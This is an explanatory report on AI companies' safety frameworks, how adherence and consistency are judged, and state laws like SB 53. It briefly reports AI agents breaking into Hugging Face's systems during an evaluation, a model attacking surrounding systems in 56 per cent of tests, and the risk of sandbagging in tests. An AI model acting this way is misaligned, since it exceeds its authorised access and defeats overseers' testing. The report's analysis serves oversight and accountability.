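# Safety frameworks and transparency rules for AI companies: what they require and how their enforcement is checked

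## What the frameworks are and what consistent enforcement means

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its frontier models, the AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. In most frameworks, the company names a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), tests its models against it, and promises that a model that crosses it will get stronger safeguards or will not be developed or released further. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, or protecting its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

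Companies adopted the first frameworks voluntarily. Since 2025, several laws have required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so breaking a commitment can now have legal as well as reputational consequences. "Enforcement" here means both a company applying its rules to its own staff, models and customers, and a regulator holding the company to its commitments.

### The documents and whom they bind

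Safety frameworks bind the company that writes them, and in practice the executives and researchers who decide whether to train or release a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a similar framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework after a model called Astra came near a critical threshold for cyber capability. Because the frameworks change, checking whether a company kept its word requires the version in force at the time.

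A system card (some companies say "model card") is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. The card binds no one because it reports what has already been done, but it is useful as public evidence of the tests that a framework calls for. Some models are covered by an addendum to an earlier card instead of a new one. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

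The usage policy tells customers what they may do with the company's models, and the company itself both looks for violations and rules on them. The 2024 announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* gives misinformation, incitement to violence and fraud as examples of what the company's usage policy forbids, and distinguishes these from the catastrophic risks that its safety framework covers.

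The last type of document is the behaviour specification, a company's published description of how its model should respond. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. The specification is written partly for the model itself, since developers use it to guide training, so it is more a target than a promise. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, it conceded that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. A model that departs from the specification has misbehaved, but the company has not necessarily broken a commitment.

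One incident can raise a separate question under each document. Suppose a customer asks a model to write software that disables a hospital's network, and the model does. The customer has broken the usage policy, and the model has presumably departed from its behaviour specification. Under the system card, the question is whether the company described the model's refusals honestly. Under the safety framework, it is whether the model had crossed a threshold for cyber capability and so should have had stronger safeguards. People who complain that a company "doesn't enforce its own rules" often have only one of these questions in mind.

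Two general standards cover how organisations manage AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. Both suit a bank that scores loan applications as well as a frontier developer, and neither sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop. A company could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without having a safety framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the company frameworks with risk-management standards and makes recommendations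 for future standards for frontier AI.

### From company policy to law

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. The British government was preparing the first international AI safety summit for 1 and 2 November, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. OpenAI (2023) published a first, "beta" Preparedness Framework on 18 December.

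A few companies had already published safety frameworks before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), pledging to publish frameworks by the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to assign roles and resources to the work and to report publicly on how it went, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Four more companies joined later.

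Companies first pledged voluntarily to write safety frameworks, and legislators then made the frameworks compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state, international and industry texts up to June 2026. It found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it (perhaps with redactions), assess the model's risks, and take measures against them. California and New York enacted laws of this kind in 2025 and Illinois approved one in 2026, while the European Union uses a code of practice attached to its AI Act. The American bills that demanded much more, such as a compulsory means of shutting a model down, failed. In CSIS's reading, the laws that passed are modest and mirror what industry already did.

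If the law tells a company to write a framework and then follow it, much of the law's strength depends on what the company chose to write. Companies have also begun to separate the documents that address legal requirements from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May of that year to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its main policy. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in the voluntary document.

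### Process rules and output rules

Process rules govern how a company plans, tests, documents and makes decisions. One example is a requirement to test a model for cyberattack ability before release and publish the result. Output rules govern what an AI system may produce, such as a ban on writing exploit code (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software).

A company complies with the process rule if it runs the test and publishes the result, even if the result is alarming. It breaks the rule if it skips the test, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under the output rule, a company is in breach as soon as the model writes one exploit, however carefully the company prepared, and a careless company complies until that happens. An inspector needs dated records from inside the company to check the process rule, but anyone with an account can look for a breach of the output rule by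 typing requests.

Safety frameworks consist mostly of process rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out controls by stage. The company contains models in sealed test environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public. Behaviour specifications contain many more output rules, but the company writes those for itself. The distinction between process and output rules matters most when a government writes them, because an official who dictates outputs dictates what a system says. Avoiding that is the main reason for keeping to process rules.

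The line between output rules and process rules isn't always clear. Anthropic undertakes to keep its classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, at least as robust as its first ones. As written, this is a duty to maintain a safeguard, but the safeguard's purpose is to stop certain answers from reaching users. A useful test is what would count as a breach. The rule is an output rule if a single bad answer is enough, and a process rule if the breach is a missing or weakened safeguard, however much that safeguard shapes the answers.

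### Adequacy, adherence, consistency and effect

Arguments about whether a company "lives up to" its framework usually mix four questions. Would the steps in the framework control the risk if the company took them (adequacy)? Did the company follow the framework (adherence)? Did it apply the framework the same way to similar cases (enforcement consistency)? And did any of this reduce harm?

The Seoul signatories treated a framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it as separate questions, and promised to explain what part outsiders play in judging each. Researchers who read only the documents can judge adequacy but not adherence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks. They list as a limitation that a written commitment may not reflect actual practice.

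A company can adhere fully to a framework that is inadequate. An invented company, Alder, has a framework that requires staff to give each model a fifty-question multiple-choice quiz on computer security before release, publish the score, and convene the safety committee if the score exceeds 90 per cent. A new model scores 94. Alder publishes the score, the committee meets, and the model goes on sale that afternoon. An auditor who checks adherence will find that Alder completed every step. But a quiz on terminology reveals little about whether a model can break into a network, and the framework gives the committee no power to delay a release or demand safeguards. More diligence would not fix these problems, because Alder already does everything it promised.

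A breach of a company's own framework can be trivial. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal. Anthropic's version log (2026) shows that the new policy extended the interval to six months because rushing had made the tests worse. That may well have been the right decision, but it also means that the same delay would no longer count as a breach. A company can improve its adherence by changing its conduct or by changing the rule, and we can't tell which it did from the number of breaches alone.

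Vague wording makes it hard to judge whether a company has followed its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can do almost anything afterwards without breaking that promise.

This kind of discretion can also lead to inconsistency. A second invented company, Birch, has a framework that restricts access to any model that gives "substantial" help to unskilled attackers. In March, its model Birch-4 completes 11 of 20 simulated break-ins. The safety committee notes that the simulated networks have no human defenders, concludes that the help would not be substantial in real life, and approves general release. In September, Birch-5, with the same safeguards, also completes 11 of 20. The committee notes that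 testers gave the model only an hour per task, concludes that the score understates what a patient attacker could achieve, and restricts Birch-5 to vetted customers while leaving Birch-4 on general release.

Each memo is defensible on its own, and neither decision breaks the framework, because "substantial" leaves room for both. The inconsistency shows only when the memos are compared. The committee may have had an innocent reason, such as learning something over the summer about how attackers work. In that case, consistency would require it to go back and apply the lesson to Birch-4. Or a large customer may have been waiting for Birch-4 in March. The documents don't settle which explanation is right, so a check on consistency has to compare pairs of decisions. Whoever does the checking has to say beforehand what makes two cases alike (measured ability, safeguards, kind of customer), because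 otherwise any small difference will serve as an excuse for treating them differently.

The same reasoning applies to usage policies, where the like cases are customers, and to behaviour specifications, where they are requests that differ only in some irrelevant detail. It is harder to apply across companies, because two developers with different frameworks can each be consistent and still treat equally dangerous models differently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. They ask for shared standards that promote consistent application, and accept that interpreting them will take judgment. Consistency also doesn't guarantee safety, since Birch could have treated its two models alike by putting both on open sale.

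The hardest of the four questions is whether a framework reduced harm, because the harms are rare and nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safeguard prevented. A year without serious harm could mean that the framework worked, that it was useless but the company was lucky, or that the models were never dangerous enough to matter. Competitors' behavior also affects total risk. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and Anthropic itself says the situation has not yet arisen. But a company could follow an adequate framework fully and total risk could still rise because of what its rivals do.

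### What accountability requires

If only the company can answer these questions, good answers do not make it accountable. Accountability requires a stated duty, evidence of what happened, a judge outside the company, and a consequence for any breach the judge finds.

The duty has to be specific enough that people can tell when it has been broken. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it has done so on time. In the same policy, it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals against which it will grade its own progress, not as hard commitments, so missing one would not be a breach, though it may be informative.

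Most of the evidence is inside the company, in test logs, committee minutes and unredacted reports, so a judge's access matters as much as its independence. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they normally have the final word. About once a year, a third party judges adherence by reviewing whether the company kept to its main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". Alder would pass such a review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different arrangement. Since November 2026, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have been assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

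Enforcement also requires someone to act on a finding that a company has broken its commitments. In a voluntary scheme, the consequence is embarrassment, or pressure from employees, customers and investors. A statute can add a penalty, as California's SB 53 does with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul pledge had no penalty, and its signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. When METR counted the published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the pledge's deadline, it found twelve. The count included none from six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR may have counted strictly, and some of the six may not have been building frontier models, but the pledge named nobody to decide whether either was a valid excuse.

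## What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework sets out a sequence of steps, from choosing which risks to cover to publishing an account of a decision. Each step depends on the one before, so an early judgement, such as deciding that a model is too similar to its predecessor to need testing, can mean that later duties never arise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is the best one to trace from start to finish because in 2026 OpenAI had to apply its strictest provisions to a real model, GPT-6 Astra.

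### Which risks count, and at what level

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to that harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet these tests. OpenAI thinks persuasion doesn't, so it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now deals with political manipulation through its Model Spec and usage rules.

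OpenAI keeps five more capabilities on a watch list, including long-range autonomy (carrying out a long attack without human direction) and sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than in real use). It promises to study these but has set no High or Critical thresholds for them. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a system built on thresholds, but it also means that a serious danger can stay outside the main commitments as long as nobody knows how to test for it.

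Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. These definitions include no numbers, so OpenAI has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many".

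Other developers set their thresholds differently. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI leaves out. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies most on numbers. It treats a model as fit for release if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted requests, and it sets a limit on lying in an honesty test. A number leaves less room for argument about a result, though the company still chooses the test. xAI's figure for restricted requests measures how often a model answers them, so a very dangerous model can meet it by refusing reliably, whereas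 OpenAI tries to measure what its model could do if it didn't refuse.

Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. The two could differ greatly if computing power limits research, because staff could then become twice as productive without models improving twice as fast.

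### Testing a model

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly cross a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model meant for the public, and software agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. Smaller models derived from one that fell below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

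Before release, OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests with warning scores set in advance. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals, and they give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff put the scores and any caveats into a Capabilities Report. The advisory group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or order a deeper study, which might involve outside evaluators or laboratory work.

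The score informs this decision, but OpenAI says that the finding also reflects "holistic judgment", including a view of how reliable the tests are. Some judgement is unavoidable, since a test can be broken or out of date. But relying on judgement also means that a committee like the one at Birch, the invented company, could reach opposite conclusions from the same score, and the framework does not require the group to compare its reasoning with earlier cases.

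The 2025 text focuses on the period before release. It calls for tests during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk. OpenAI has since moved towards checking earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The paper described as an aspiration a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practices. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of a model's life.

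Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no tests. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, because the extra work no longer depends on whether the company can persuade itself that the model is just below the threshold.

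### From High to Critical

A High finding in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights to a High standard, to put safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access, and to put safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) in place before large-scale internal use. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, is about when the misalignment safeguards are required.

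For each way the harm could happen, staff identify safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and the level it has to reach. A Safeguards Report sets out this reasoning and the risk that remains. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this standard "super vague", since sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any level of danger. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI's examples of safeguards don't make the standard more specific, because the company says they are only illustrations. The procedure still has some value, since staff must write down what they expect each safeguard to achieve, and someone could later use that record to hold them accountable. But OpenAI has committed only to producing an argument that it finds satisfactory,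 not to any particular level of safety.

At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. For each tracked category, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This instruction was tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, continued the work that did, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

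OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. If the new monitoring system raised a top-priority alarm, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale two days later.

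Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the duty began. If it began with the formal finding on 1 September, there was nothing to halt as long as OpenAI already had adequate safeguards that day, as it said it did. If it began when OpenAI first suspected that the model was Critical, the company needed a Critical standard in place to justify continuing training in August. The framework gives some support to the stricter reading, because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But the word "halt" appears only beside the Critical threshold itself.

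It is also unclear what counts as having "specified" a standard. The framework's appendix describes safeguards for High models only. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, and OpenAI could reasonably call that the specification. But the section appeared on the same day as the finding that those safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had no earlier text to measure them against. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It began the rewrite in August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI then judged Astra by the old thresholds. This was probably not a breach, because OpenAI had only said it expected to update the framework first and had not promised to.

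OpenAI slowed down, and it says the delays were costly. But its two-week pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI might have paused after that even without the framework.

### Who decides, what the public sees, and how the text changes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, but only the board can overrule the chief executive, and the directors would have to find out about a problem and choose to act.

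OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many people must do the work. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. Even if the report was right, disbanding the team would not necessarily have broken the framework, which makes leadership responsible for "resourcing" the work but doesn't specify what resources are required.

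At Anthropic, too, the chief executive normally makes the final decision, but in April 2026 the company gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors. Anthropic now has to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can request an external review of a risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. That approval prevents the company from hiring reviewers who are likely to be lenient, which is a weakness of voluntary review.

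OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for releasing a model. The promise applies to "major deployments", has no deadline, and lets OpenAI summarise or redact to protect safety or intellectual property. If a model is beyond the High capability threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards.

OpenAI follows the same steps to change the framework as it does to release a model. The advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. OpenAI must review the text at least once a year, but it does not have to change it or announce that the review took place.

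The table sorts the main promises by strength. Firm duties apply to every covered model or on a fixed schedule. Conditional duties apply only once a condition is met, and the company itself often judges whether it has been.

| Subject | Firm duty ("will") | Conditional duty | Statement of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: testing | Run automated tests on every covered model before release | Work with outside testers if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testers are available | Keep improving test methods |
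| OpenAI: safeguards | None that applies to every model | Sufficiently minimise risk before releasing a High model, and during development of a Critical one | Improve safeguards over time |
| OpenAI: publication | Publish results and reasoning for major releases | Describe safeguards if the model is beyond High | Share findings on watch-list risks where feasible |
| OpenAI: the framework | Review it at least once a year | Correct breaches that an investigation confirms | Update it before any model reaches Critical |
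| Anthropic: risk management | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Use reviewers whom the Trust approves | Meet the goals in the safety roadmap |

OpenAI's unconditional duties nearly all concern testing and paperwork, while every duty to protect the public applies only once OpenAI finds that a threshold has been crossed. This is reasonable because a harmless model doesn't need heavy protection, but it also gives a company in a hurry more reason to avoid that finding than any other.

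### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements in a risk category if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system in that category without comparable safeguards. An attacker would use the unprotected system, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent much less harm while still burdening its customers. OpenAI may make the change only if it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and must acknowledge it publicly. The company must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

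These conditions are better than an unrestricted exit, but they don't stop a gradual decline. If one company's safeguards drop far below the rest, a second company can settle just above it, and a third just above the second, and both will have kept their promise to be more careful than another company. The limit on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but once a dangerous model is available to everyone, one more will seldom seem to add much risk.

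Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival with weaker safeguards could therefore lead the group to accept safeguards it would otherwise have found insufficient, without OpenAI invoking the clause. The duty to tell the public applies only when OpenAI invokes it.

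Other companies have built the same idea into their thresholds or their general terms. To meet the threshold in Meta's 2025 framework, a model has to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that adds little to what others already offer might never meet it. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. That is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require proof or an announcement. Anthropic went further in 2026 by changing the policy itself.

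### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic built its original policy around AI Safety Levels, tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures. In May 2025, version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

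Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but it turned some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND for protecting model weights against routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic would no longer have to reach that level on its own before building a more dangerous model. Semafor reported at the time that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In exchange, Anthropic promised the regular risk reports, the public safety roadmap and the external reviews.

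Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company made the change because it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful. It is weaker if a pause by a leading company would make governments or other developers take the danger seriously, which was part of the case for making such promises. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there isn't evidence to settle which view is right.

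Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was smaller than it looked because the old policy allowed for it. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and the old text warned that the company might give up key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and he expected some of them to be upset.

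A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed, arguing that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. The commenter had read the policy as unconditional and called the change to a conditional one "massive". A right to amend a promise is different from a condition inside the promise. Under the old text, Anthropic would have owed a pause whatever its rivals did, and could have avoided it only by changing the policy in public, perhaps with the dangerous model already built. Under the new text, it can continue without changing the policy if its rivals haven't paused.

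The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also concluded that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments. He thought the company would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. But he gave it credit for saying so early, since withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly or rewriting it just before a release.

The old promise was never enforceable, as Karnofsky says, but the critics are right that it still had value. Employees, customers and legislators could plan around an unconditional promise, and breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which every company can do with or without a framework.

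### The separate document for California

By the time Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had already written another policy for regulators. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties under California's new law. Developers it covers must publish a framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as well.

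The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, claims that the stronger of Anthropic's two documents is not the binding one. Anthropic's own words support the part about which document is binding. In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and when it announced version 3.0, it said that it met its legal duties through other documents, including the compliance framework. Calling a document voluntary isn't enough to take it outside a law, so a regulator might argue that the scaling policy counts too, but Anthropic's statements make that argument harder.

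The voluntary policy was more clearly the stronger document when the compliance framework appeared than it is now, because it still contained the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment two months later. The voluntary policy still contains valuable promises about risk reports, outside reviewers and the Trust, but if the compliance framework doesn't repeat them, Anthropic could remove them in the same way.

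A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that if a state could fine a company for missing any published goal, the company's lawyers would delete the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company was trying to do. The drawback is that readers can mistake an aspiration for an enforceable duty, especially when the aspiration is better known.

A framework written to meet legal requirements can be broader than a company's voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework has no threshold for manipulation. Comparing the two kinds of document therefore requires checking each risk separately.

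### What a system card lets a reader check

A system card covers one model at its release, while a risk report of the kind Anthropic now publishes covers all the company's deployed models. The risk report can therefore reveal dangers that arise when several models are used together or when circumstances change after release. Outsiders can use both documents to check whether the company published on time, ran the kinds of test its framework calls for, and drew conclusions that follow from the results it reports.

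Astra is a good example because OpenAI published much of its evidence for the card in advance, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In case the answers had leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

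The framework's definition of Critical refers to flaws of all severity levels in many critical systems, while the published examples involve a handful of targets. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied its threshold cautiously, classing Astra as Critical on less evidence than a literal reading would require. Outsiders can draw this kind of conclusion only because the company published both the rule and the results.

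The evidence on safeguards is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but readers can't tell whether the requests resembled the work of skilled attackers without seeing them. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has other systems that should stop some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a success rate for attacks against the model and these systems together, which is the number that matters most for the risk to the public.

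OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI said that these were simulations without the usual cyber safeguards. It did not say how many tests it ran, and no attempts in 20 tests would be much weaker evidence than none in 2,000. A model that recognised the test might also behave better in it than in real use, which is why sandbagging is on OpenAI's watch list.

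OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, says the company had significantly strengthened its protections. The advisory group and the chief executive were responsible for deciding whether those protections were strong enough. *Path to Astra* gives the conclusion that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but doesn't mention what the group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, or how much risk the company thought remained. The framework gives OpenAI's employees, but not the public, the right to ask for a summary of the group's recommendation.

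## How laws make a company's own framework binding

California, New York and Illinois all give safety frameworks legal force in the same way. The legislature lists the subjects a framework must address, the company writes the content, and the state can fine the company for failing to follow its framework or for making false statements about it. None of the three sets a danger level at which a developer must stop, or specifies the tests a developer must run.

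The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. Two more states have since passed their own laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three use the same core template.

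SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework is binding mainly because of the words "comply with". If the law required only publication, a company could publish a framework and then ignore it without violating SB 53.

### Whom California's law covers

In SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

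Only large developers must write a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A company that has raised billions from investors but sold very little would not be required to have a framework, however capable its model. Computing power is a better measure, but outsiders can't easily tell how much a company used. The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, and from 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can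 verify who is covered.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

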